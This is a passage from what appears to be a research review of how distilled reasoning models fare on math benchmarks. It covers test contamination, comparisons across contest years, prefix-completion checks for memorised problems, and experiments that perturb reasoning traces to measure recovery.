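Researchers can also test for answer recall without editing any problems, by comparing a model's scores on old and new contests. A model cannot have memorised problems from a contest held after its developers collected the training data. A much lower score on that contest than on an older one could be due to contamination, meaning that the training data contained test problems or close copies. A more direct method is to check whether the model can reproduce the text of the old problems.

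### Contests held after training

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models on competitions from 2025, usually within days of each contest. DeepSeek released R1 and the models distilled from it in January 2025, before the AIME and the harder Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) in February and the Brown University Math Olympiad (BRUMO) in April. Each model answered each problem four times. The table also includes the scores DeepSeek reported for AIME 2024, which was held nearly a year before the models came out.

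| Model | Type | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | BRUMO 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Teacher | 79.8% | 70.0% | 41.7% | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Student | 72.6% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Student | 70.0% | 55.0% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Student | 69.7% | 49.2% | 31.7% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Student | 28.9% | 20.0% | 11.7% | – |
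| o1 (medium effort) | Frontier, early 2025 | – | 81.7% | 48.3% | – |
| o3-mini (high effort) | Frontier, early 2025 | – | 86.7% | 67.5% | – |

The 32-billion-parameter distilled model solved 60% of the problems on an exam written after DeepSeek trained it. Most of its ability therefore cannot come from memorized answers, but it might come from memorized methods, because new contest problems can often be solved with familiar techniques.

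R1 and all four students did worse on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. R1 lost 9.8 points, or 0.53 in log-odds, and the students lost 8.9 to 20.5 points, or 0.49 to 0.87 in log-odds. Three of the four students fell further than R1 on both measures, but even the largest difference from R1's drop in log-odds, 0.34 for the 14-billion-parameter student, has a standard error of about 0.27. DeepSeek and MathArena also used different test settings, which makes the scores harder to compare.

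*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison, because all five of its models start from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and are tested in the same setup. One is a student trained on only 920 of R1's traces, on problems from past AIME exams. Three others were trained with reinforcement learning and no teacher.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Points lost | Share lost | Change in log-odds |
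|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student of R1 | 61.2% | 50.0% | 11.2 | 18% | 0.46 |
| DAPO-32B | 50.6% | 32.9% | 17.7 | 35% | 0.74 |
| ORZ-32B | 41.9% | 33.3% | 8.6 | 21% | 0.37 |
| SimpleRL-32B | 27.3% | 10.2% | 17.1 | 63% | 1.20 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (base) | 16.8% | 8.3% | 8.5 | 51% | 0.80 |

The student lost the smallest share of its score, and only ORZ-32B had a smaller change in log-odds. Distillation on old AIME problems did not make the student unusually dependent on AIME 2024.

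### Harder contest or leaked contest

A lower score on a newer contest may only mean that the contest was harder. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model scored 60.0% on AIME and 33.3% on HMMT in the same month, then 68.3% on BRUMO two months later, and it had not been trained on any of the three. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 62.5% on AIME 2024, 45.8% on AIME 2025 and 55.0% on AIME 2026, according to *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026). Someone comparing only the first two years might have attributed the whole 16.7-point drop to leakage, but the model regained more than half of it on AIME 2026.

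Balunovic and colleagues used human results to correct for difficulty. They assumed that a model should hold the same rank among human contestants in both years, so that

expected 2024 score = Q₂₄(F₂₅(s)),

where s is the model's 2025 score, F₂₅(s) is the share of people who scored below s in 2025, and Q₂₄ is the 2024 score at that rank. For example, suppose a model's 60% in 2025 beats 95% of contestants, and the same rank in 2024 required 65%. If the model actually scored 75% on the 2024 exam, difficulty leaves ten points unexplained.

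Many models scored 10 to 20 points above the expected value on AIME 2024. QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba model that preceded the teacher of OpenThinker3, scored about 40 points above it. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, whose older problems are less likely to be in training sets. Balunovic and colleagues conclude that AIME 2024 is contaminated for most leading models.

The correction assumes that a contest that is harder for people is equally harder for models, which may not be true. Across the 2025 contests, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student solved 71.7% of the number theory problems but only 42.2% of the combinatorics problems. Replacing four number theory problems with combinatorics problems in a 30-problem exam would lower its expected score by about four percentage points, even if people found both versions equally hard.

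Models that never saw the old contest can replace people as the control for difficulty, but they need to be similar in ability to the student. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports scores for twelve runs of on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own traces and learns from the teacher's assessment of them. The six runs that scored above 42% on AIME 2025 all did better on AIME 2026, while the six that scored below 40% all did worse. Which exam was harder depended on the model's strength, so a weak control could give the wrong correction for a strong student.

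### A newly written twin of GSM8K

Writing a new test to match the old one avoids much of this difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Human annotators wrote new problems with the same range of solution steps, without help from a language model. The researchers kept 1,205 of them, chosen so that the sizes of the answers matched too, and called the set GSM1k. When other people saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. People working for 15 minutes solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set was probably no harder.

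The worst models lost up to 8% in accuracy on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models lost accuracy at almost every size, while the frontier models of 2024 hardly lost any. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a loss. It seems unlikely that the company kept the old test out of the training data for that model alone, so Zhang and colleagues lean towards thinking that a strong enough model can solve new problems at this level even if it has seen the old ones. The weaker models could reason too. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

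Leaked text explains only part of the losses. Zhang and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K. This had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the accuracy the model lost on GSM1k, or about 13% of the variation in ranks. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, one of the worst-affected models, assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scores each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this process passed on the correct reasoning without the problems themselves. A teacher's reasoning traces could conceivably do the same, but the GSM1k results date from mid-2024, before any models were distilled from R1, so they don't test this for those models.

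### Completing a problem from its opening

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for leaked text directly by giving models the opening of a test problem and counting how often they reproduced the rest word for word. One MATH problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only these words, Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, which is about whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Llama-3.1-8B, the control, made up a different question about divisors.

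The table shows the share of problems for which each model, given the first 60% of the text, reproduced the rest exactly. Qwen2.5 dates from September 2024 and Qwen3 from April 2025. The LiveMathBench edition is from May 2025 and has 100 problems.

| Model | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 42.2% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 33.7% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
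| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 32.0% | 41.0% | 23.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The result for AIME 2024 rests on few problems, but completing six of 30 problems from one year and none from the next would happen by chance only about one time in forty. Completion rates also depend on how much of each problem the model is shown. Given the first 80% of the text, even Llama completed 13% of AIME 2024 and 10% of AIME 2025, presumably because many of these problems end with a stock phrase. Not every old test has leaked. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of the 272 problems in MinervaMath, a set from 2022.

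About three-quarters of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 looks like answer recall. With sixteen attempts per problem, the model answered 18.3% correctly when given the full text and 14.2% when given only the first 40%, which will often stop before the question itself. On AIME 2025, the same cut reduced its score from 6.9% to zero.

Right answers from partial problems are weaker evidence of leakage on MATH, because the solver can sometimes guess the missing text. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the tuned version of the control, correctly answered 15.0% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of the text and 43.6% when given all of it. The untuned Llama provides little evidence here because it correctly answered only 1.6% of the complete problems under the same settings.

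The tuned Llama scored 5.4% on AIME 2024 and 0.4% on AIME 2025, although it could answer almost none of the problems from either exam when given only part of their text. So AIME 2025 was probably harder for weak models, whether or not AIME 2024 had leaked.

### What a student inherits from its base model

All the 7-billion-parameter students in the DeepSeek, OpenThinker and OpenReasoning families descend from Qwen2.5 models, so they may have inherited leaked problems before distillation. Wu and colleagues did not test any of them. The closest model they tested is Qwen3-8B, which is partly distilled. It completed none of the AMC problems, while its base model completed 41%. The later training may have erased the memorized problems, or it may only have stopped the model from continuing the text, since a model trained to answer questions may respond to half a problem in some other way. A low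 completion rate therefore does not rule out leakage, though a high one is good evidence of it.

A rough calculation shows how much inheritance could matter. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Hochlehnert and colleagues and Guha and colleagues both measured a fall of 13.3 points between its scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Suppose the student kept every answer that its base model could give from 40% of the text, 14.2% of the exam, and would otherwise have solved those problems at its AIME 2025 rate of 38%. Inherited answers would then add

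14.2 × (1 − 0.38) = 8.8 points

to its AIME 2024 score, about two-thirds of the fall.

OpenThinker3-7B comes from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B line, whose base model could answer only 4.6% of AIME 2024 from the same amount of text. By the same calculation, inherited answers would explain only about two points of the student's 15.7-point fall, so most of the fall must have another cause, such as a harder exam or leakage through the student's own training questions. If inherited answers were the main reason for such falls, DeepSeek's student should have lost more than OpenThinker3-7B, although exams of 30 problems are too small to settle this.

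Fine-tuning can also make a model more likely to recall answers that its base model memorised. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, reinforcement learning with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, even though such rewards carry no information about mathematics. The same training did not help Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards bring out memorised answers, but part of the effect came from formatting. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% on MATH-500 when given the bare problem and 50.6% when the problem was in a chat format, so training that only gets it used to the format can raise its score without improving its mathematics. Training on a teacher's traces could also bring out memorised answers or get a model used to a format.

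### Screening the training questions

Developers of distillation datasets try to remove test problems before the teacher writes its traces or before training begins. A common method is to discard any example that shares a long enough run of words with a test problem. Another method converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then discards examples whose lists are too close to that of a test problem. Guha and colleagues removed examples from the OpenThinker data that were highly similar to their test problems.

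A filter based on shared words misses problems that have the same mathematics in different words. The first problem of AIME 2025 concerns the number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, these numerals mean b + 7 and 9b + 7. Someone had already asked on Quora for which b the first divides the second. The two questions share hardly any words but have the same solution. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56, which leaves b = 21 and b = 49. A stricter filter would catch more such cases, but it would also discard many harmless problems that use the same technique.

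Balunovic and colleagues found similar problems online for eight of the 30 questions in AIME 2025 and for one in HMMT 2025. They judged that these were mostly easier questions and did not affect the overall results. That is reasonable for a model that solves nearly everything, but DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student solved only six problems on average, so the eight with solutions online could account for much of its score. A near-copy that gets past the filter may also influence a model more in a distillation set than on the web, because with OpenThinker3's sixteen traces per question, the student would train on the same solution many times.

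Problems from older contests have usually leaked into training questions. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) compares AIME problems with the questions used to train DAPO and removes those that overlap with its training or validation data. This left only two of 30 problems from 2022 and four from 2023, but all 60 from 2024 and 2025. DAPO's questions were used for reinforcement learning, but distillation sets such as OpenR1 also include problems from public contest sites.

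OpenThinker2-7B scored 60.7% on AIME 2024 and 38.7% on AIME 2025, a drop of 22 points. OpenThinker3-7B, whose mathematics questions were machine-written, dropped 15.7 points. About 600,000 of OpenThinker2-7B's million training examples came from OpenR1. Near-copies of 2024 problems in OpenR1 could explain the larger drop, but so could chance.

Developers can also fit a training recipe to a test without training on its problems. Guha and colleagues chose between recipes partly by their scores on AIME 2024, and tested on AIME 2025 only after those choices were final. This would tend to inflate the AIME 2024 scores. Yet between the second and third versions of OpenThinker, the score rose by 8.3 points on AIME 2024 and by 14.6 on AIME 2025, so tuning to AIME 2024 does not explain the third version's improvement.

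### Leakage and hard variants

Leaked problems raise a model's score on the original problems, which widens the measured drop when those problems are changed. This fits MetaMath's losses on simple edits of MATH's training problems, and the large loose drop on AMC 2023 that VAR-MATH found for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But if a model has never seen the original problem, it has no stored answer to repeat, so its failure on a hard variant must have another cause, such as added difficulty or a method learned from other problems.

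Researchers could use new contests to test whether leaked problems explain the drop in accuracy on changed problems. They could write hard variants of AIME 2026 problems, give them to student models released in 2025, and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop on equally difficult variants of AIME 2024 problems. A larger drop for AIME 2024 would suggest that the original problems had leaked. If the drops were the same, answer recall would not be the cause.

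## Training experiments and reasoning traces

To show whether distillation itself causes brittleness, an experiment has to start from one base model and change only the training. In the closest experiments of this kind, researchers keep the problem the same but interfere with the model's reasoning trace while it is solving, then check whether it still reaches the right answer.

### Misleading and helpful steps

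In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2026) tested 15 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They cut off a model's reasoning trace partway through a problem, added "Wait. Let me think" and the opening fifth of the same model's trace for a different question, and had the model continue. In their illustration, a model is solving x = √(11 − 2x) + 4 when the inserted text switches to carbon-14 dating. The model continues with the carbon-14 problem and reports a maximum age instead of x = 5.

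A model's recovery rate is its share of correct answers after such an insertion. The main results cover 200 mathematics problems that all 15 models had solved on all eight attempts. This is a control that many perturbation studies lack, since a model with that record would rarely fail a ninth attempt without the insertion. The table shows eleven of the models. The last column shows the result when Li and Goyal kept the first paragraph of the model's own trace and put the distraction after it.

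| Model | Training | Average on five tests | Recovery, all positions | Recovery, distraction at the start | The same, first paragraph kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Student of R1 | 47.5% | 60.6% | 44.0% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Student of R1 | 64.6% | 73.5% | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Student of R1 | 72.3% | 69.8% | 21.0% | 74.5% |
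| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Student of R1, then reinforcement learning | 55.3% | 82.4% | 61.5% | 97.0% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | Student of QwQ-32B | 59.2% | 95.2% | 89.0% | 96.5% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | Student of QwQ-32B | 72.1% | 85.6% | 81.5% | 93.0% |
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 80.5% | 79.7% | 53.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Student of larger Qwen3 models | 59.9% | 98.4% | 97.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reinforcement learning | 81.0% | 71.8% | 32.5% | 75.0% |
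| LIMO-32B | Fine-tuned on 817 examples | 67.3% | 29.3% | 18.0% | 58.0% |
| AM-Thinking-32B | Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 82.6% | 33.4% | 16.5% | 55.0% |

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to recovery. Li and Goyal conclude that models with stronger benchmark scores are often more fragile. AM-Thinking-32B had the best average benchmark score and the second-worst recovery, while Qwen3-1.7B recovered almost every time. But the rank correlation between benchmark score and recovery is only −0.21 across the 15 models, and it shrinks to −0.02 without LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B, so the apparent link between strength and fragility depends largely on those two models.

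Each distraction was a fixed share of the model's own trace, so models with longer traces received longer distractions. This difference in length does not seem to explain the results. When Li and Goyal used distractions from five other models instead, AM-Thinking-32B recovered 33.9% of the time, almost the same as before, although DeepSeek's smallest student improved from 60.6% to 68.8%.

Many failures seem to come from losing track of which question to answer. Models usually restate the problem at the start of their traces, and most recovered far more often when Li and Goyal kept that paragraph. With a distraction near the start, the recovery rate of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student rose from 21.0% to 74.5%. The paragraph repeated a question already in the prompt and added no new mathematics, so neither answer recall nor method recall explains such a failure well.

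In the companion test, Li and Goyal inserted helpful steps from a stronger model. They took problems that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts and began its trace with the first 20% to 80% of the stronger model's trace. On a common set of such problems, none of the ten models tested solved more than 9.2%. Some of those successes may not be due to the help, since a model can sometimes solve such a problem alone. On sets chosen separately for each model, the models solved 20% to 35%, but 18.6% of the inserted passages already contained the answer.

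Students did only slightly better when they continued traces from their own teachers rather than from other models. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student solved 22.0% of its problems when it continued traces from R1, its teacher, and 19.6% when it continued traces from QwQ-32B. If the student had memorized R1's full solutions, the start of an R1 trace should have led it to reproduce the rest. However, the test covers only problems the student usually fails, so it cannot rule out recall on the ones it solves.

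### What correct traces pass on

The 15 models differ in many ways besides their teachers, so Li and Goyal also trained their own. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters using only correct traces from three teachers: AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B. The students of all three scored about the same on MATH-500, but after 300 training steps, the students of AM-Thinking-32B recovered significantly less often than the others at both sizes.

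A student can thus inherit poor recovery from a teacher even when its training traces contain no wrong final answers. Li and Goyal attribute this to the style of the reasoning. A plausible mechanism is that the training loss teaches the student to predict the next token in the teacher's traces. Suppose that one teacher solves every problem without a misstep, while another often makes errors, rereads the question, and corrects them. Both can reach the right answer every time, but only the second teacher's traces contain examples of recovering from an error. Li and Goyal did not test this mechanism. Researchers could do so by deleting the recovery passages from one set of traces and training a second student on the shortened version.

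The finding is based on only one teacher with poor recovery, and a student's recovery rate does not always match its teacher's. Both OpenThinker3 models recovered more often than QwQ-32B, which generated their training traces. The controlled comparison supports the narrower conclusion that the choice of teacher can change a student's recovery rate while barely changing its benchmark score. It also shows that distillation can make the same base model more or less robust, depending on which model generated the traces.

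LIMO-32B's poor result suggested that training on a few carefully chosen examples might harm recovery. Li and Goyal trained 3-billion-parameter models on sets of 600, about 800, and more than 8,000 examples. The small sets made recovery erratic, though not always worse. Versions of a model saved at different points in training had similar benchmark scores but very different recovery rates. The results of a study that tests one released student may therefore depend partly on when its developers stopped training.

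### Distillation and reinforcement learning

Li and Goyal then compared more fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They took the students of AM-Thinking-32B after 400 steps, when fine-tuning had stopped helping, and trained one copy of each with reinforcement learning and another for 100 more steps on the teacher's traces. Reinforcement learning raised recovery by 15.3% and 28.9%, apparently in percentage points, and closed the gap with the students of the other two teachers. Benchmark scores rose by only 5.4% to 7.6%. They think this is probably because reinforcement learning exposes a model to its own failed attempts and rewards it when it recovers.

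Two released models, DeepScaleR-1.5B and DeepMath-1.5B, fit this pattern. Both were made by training DeepSeek's smallest distilled model further with reinforcement learning, and they recovered 82.4% and 88.0% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the original model. DeepScaleR also lost less accuracy than the original on the reworded problems of MathRobust-LV. But AM-Thinking-32B also had reinforcement learning after distillation and recovered poorly, so the combination does not guarantee good recovery.

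These experiments show that reinforcement learning can repair a weakness in a distilled model, but not that distillation caused the weakness, because none of the models compared was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* included such models, and its distilled model still performed well, but it was tested on a newer contest rather than on edited problems.

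*Bridging SFT and RL* (2026) compares fine-tuning alone with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, again without altered problems. Adding reinforcement learning raised the average on five math tests from 44.1% to 47.7% but lowered the average on two science tests from 50.0% to 48.3%. One of the science tests, GPQA Diamond, offers four choices per question, and both models scored just under 25%, about what guessing would give. The drop therefore comes almost entirely from the other science test, and it is little evidence of how the models would handle altered math problems.

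The brittleness of small students may also reflect a poor match with their teachers, if the traces are too demanding for them to learn from properly. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that models with up to 3 billion parameters do not consistently benefit from long traces or from larger teachers. These models did better with a mixture of long and short traces, or of traces from larger and smaller teachers. This explanation would fit MathRobust-LV, where the two students with 1.5 billion parameters had the clearest losses. It fits Li and Goyal's results less well, since OpenThinker3-1.5B was among the best at recovering.

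For a full test, researchers would train copies of one base model on the same questions in three ways, using a teacher's traces, reinforcement learning, or the model's own correct solutions. The model trained on its own solutions would show whether any harm comes from the teacher or from fine-tuning in general. Researchers could then pick versions of the three models with equal scores on the original problems and compare them on problems with new numbers, rewordings or distractors, and on hard variants.

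### Memorisation and generalisation together

The second claim, that models recall solutions instead of reasoning, assumes that they cannot do both. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examines this assumption with Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A program generates the puzzles, so the researchers knew which ones a model had seen in training.

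Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "Ann is a knave and I am a knave". Ben cannot be a knight, because his statement would make him a knave. He is therefore a knave, his statement is false, and Ann must be a knight. If Ben's "and" is changed to "or", he cannot be a knave, because his statement would then be true. Ben is therefore the knight and Ann the knave. The changed puzzle requires the same kind of reasoning, but both answers have switched.

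Xie and colleagues' program made similar changes by replacing a whole statement or one part of it, keeping only versions with a new answer. Other changes affected just the language, such as unusual names or a different order of statements. They then calculated a memorisation score:

score = accuracy × (1 − consistency) = (puzzles solved − puzzles solved both before and after the change) / all puzzles,

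where consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. For example, a model might solve 900 of its 1,000 training puzzles but only 400 of those 900 in altered form. Its consistency is 400/900, or 44%, and its memorisation score is (900 − 400)/1,000, or 50%.

Like a strict score, this measure counts inconsistency. A model that solves every puzzle 60% of the time, whether or not it has seen the puzzle before, would score 0.6 × (1 − 0.6), or 24%. With one altered version per puzzle, this kind of inconsistency alone can produce a score of at most 25%. Xie and colleagues measured scores of about 50% on training puzzles with eight people, so chance variation between attempts cannot fully explain them. Scores were also generally lower on new puzzles.

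In experiments that fine-tuned two 2024 models, Meta's Llama3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, memorisation and generalisation grew together. As training went on, the models' memorisation scores rose, but so did their accuracy on puzzles they had never seen. The share of solved training puzzles that they lost after a change fell. The memorisation score can rise while this share falls because the model solves many more puzzles. For example, if a model early in training solves 300 of 1,000 puzzles and still solves 60 of them after the change, it loses 80% of its solved puzzles and has a score of 24%. If it later solves 900 and keeps 400, it loses only 56% of its solved puzzles but has a score of 50%.

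After training on the answers to 10,000 puzzles with eight people, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none. Guessing can't explain this gain, because a random guess would be right only once in 256 attempts. Evidence that a model has memorised its training problems therefore doesn't rule out that it has also learned something else.

The fine-tuned models' accuracy still fell to nearly zero when the text defined knights as liars and knaves as truthful. This change does not make the logic harder, since a solver can work out who lies and then swap the labels. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models ignored the new definition because they associate knights with honesty. This is close to a case of models reusing a remembered method on a problem changed without added difficulty, which is hard to find in studies of competition mathematics. But the training used steps written by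 a program, or answers alone, not a stronger model's traces.

### Whether a written step determines the answer

Researchers often read traces to decide why a model failed, which makes sense only if the written steps affect the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by introducing an error into one step of a correct solution, deleting everything after it, and making the model continue. The model could follow the error, correct it openly, or reach the right answer without mentioning it. The table gives the share of continuations in which the error led to a wrong answer. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

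| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Written steps mattered more on tasks that the model found hard. When Jia and Mu changed a number in Gemma's written steps, the model followed the error 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% of the time on long arithmetic expressions. Gemma could presumably work out the answers to the easier GSM8K problems again from the question, but on the long expressions it depended on the results it had already written down.

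The comparison suggesting that DeepSeek's student is unusually robust has several weaknesses. Jia and Mu changed only the short solution that follows the model's long reasoning, so if that reasoning stayed in the model's context, the student could have found the right answer there. The student also solved only 38.5% of GSM8K in their setup, whereas Li and Goyal measured 94.3% on the harder MATH-500, so the sample of correct solutions may be unrepresentative. Jia and Mu credit reinforcement learning for the low error rates, but DeepSeek trained this student only by fine-tuning. If the result holds up, the student must have learned from R1's traces to resist errors or kept that ability from its base model.

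Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, found much greater harm on GSM8K. For example, in a problem where Mona joins nine groups of four other players, they changed the first step from 9 × 4 = 36 to 9 × 4 = 15. Such errors reduced small models' accuracy by 50% to 60% and larger models' accuracy by much less. They altered GSM8K's reference solutions, while Jia and Mu used correct solutions that the model had written. This may explain part of the disagreement, because a model is more likely to be able to redo its own solution. None of their 13 models was a student from the DeepSeek, OpenThinker or OpenReasoning families.

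### Small interruptions and expressions of doubt

A larger experiment, reported in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), altered the long reasoning traces of nine models, including several of DeepSeek's distilled models, on 600 olympiad problems that all nine could solve. Each trace was interrupted at five points with one of seven changes, such as a wrong step, a false fact, random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. Most models recovered nearly every time, and DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model was the least robust.

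These results look much better than Li and Goyal's, partly because the interruptions were smaller. Von Recum and colleagues inserted only the opening of an unrelated line of thought, after at least a tenth of the original trace, so the model had usually restated the problem. They also counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of eight continuations were right, so a model that recovered in 80% of attempts at every problem would count as robust on 94% of them. In Li and Goyal's test, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student recovered in 77% to 83% of attempts when the distraction came a fifth of the way through or later, so the results may not conflict.

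Recovery can make a trace much longer. The Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the rest of the trace by 665% for the 1.5-billion-parameter student, 124% for the 7-billion-parameter student and 54% for the 14-billion-parameter student. Under a tight token limit, the smallest student would appear much more brittle than the others even if it could eventually have recovered.

Paraphrasing the trace while keeping its meaning harmed accuracy most consistently. Another language model rewrote the trace up to the interruption, which reduced expressions of doubt from the usual 15% or so of sentences to about 7%. The models then continued in the same confident style, and several wrote much shorter traces and made more mistakes. In a separate test on logic problems, adding the word "Wait" after an early unrelated passage raised the share of problems on which models were robust by about 20 percentage points.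 Phrases that look like mannerisms can therefore help a model recover, which makes it more plausible that a student model inherits robustness from its teacher's style.

### What a trace reveals about recall

A fluent trace does not prove that a model reasoned its way to the answer. Distillation trains a student to imitate the text of a teacher's solutions, including phrases such as "let me check", whether or not a real check follows. Jia and Mu found that Gemma reached the right answer on GSM8K without mentioning the changed step in 94.5% of cases. The written solution could be wrong even when the answer was right, so the answer must have come from some other process.

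Gemma could have remembered the answer, or it could have recalculated it without writing the calculation down. Xie and colleagues found evidence that such unwritten reasoning is possible. Models trained only on the final answers to puzzles could solve new ones. A simple classifier could also tell true statements about a puzzle from false ones almost perfectly, using activations from the middle layers of the trained Llama3-8B. It did much worse on the same model before it was trained on the puzzles.

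Trace interventions would give better evidence of recall if researchers combined them with edited problems. They could insert the same kind of wrong step into solutions of an old contest problem and of a version with new numbers. A model that has memorised the published answer can ignore the error on the old problem but not on the new version. If the model recovered without mentioning the error much more often on the old problem, and the arithmetic was equally hard, answer recall would be the likely reason. To test for method recall, researchers could start the trace of a hard variant with a correct first step of the method it requires and see whether the model returns to the original method.

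### Whether robustness training carries over

Training on altered problems usually helps with the same kind of alteration, but the benefit may not extend to other kinds. MetaMath, for example, was trained on several rewordings of each problem but still lost most of its accuracy on those problems after simple edits.

Zhang and colleagues trained models to resist misleading hints and report that the benefits extend to other kinds of distracting context. In their control experiments, neither extra computation nor a fixed set of hints accounted for the gains. On MATH-Perturb, however, the performance gap between simple and hard edits narrowed by only about two problems out of 115.

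A training method that makes one model more robust may fail on another, even when the kind of alteration stays the same. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) describes experiments in which models had to find the wrong step in altered solutions. Training on a teacher's explanations raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b, a small open OpenAI model, from 24% to 59%. The same method worked poorly for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, which improved from 14% to 82% with a different form of fine-tuning.

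The clearest case of transfer comes from Li and Goyal, who trained student models with reinforcement learning on ordinary, unaltered mathematics problems. The models became much better at recovering from unrelated passages, which the training had not included. Li and Goyal tried this on only two small models, both taught by AM-Thinking-32B, and did not test either on edited problems.
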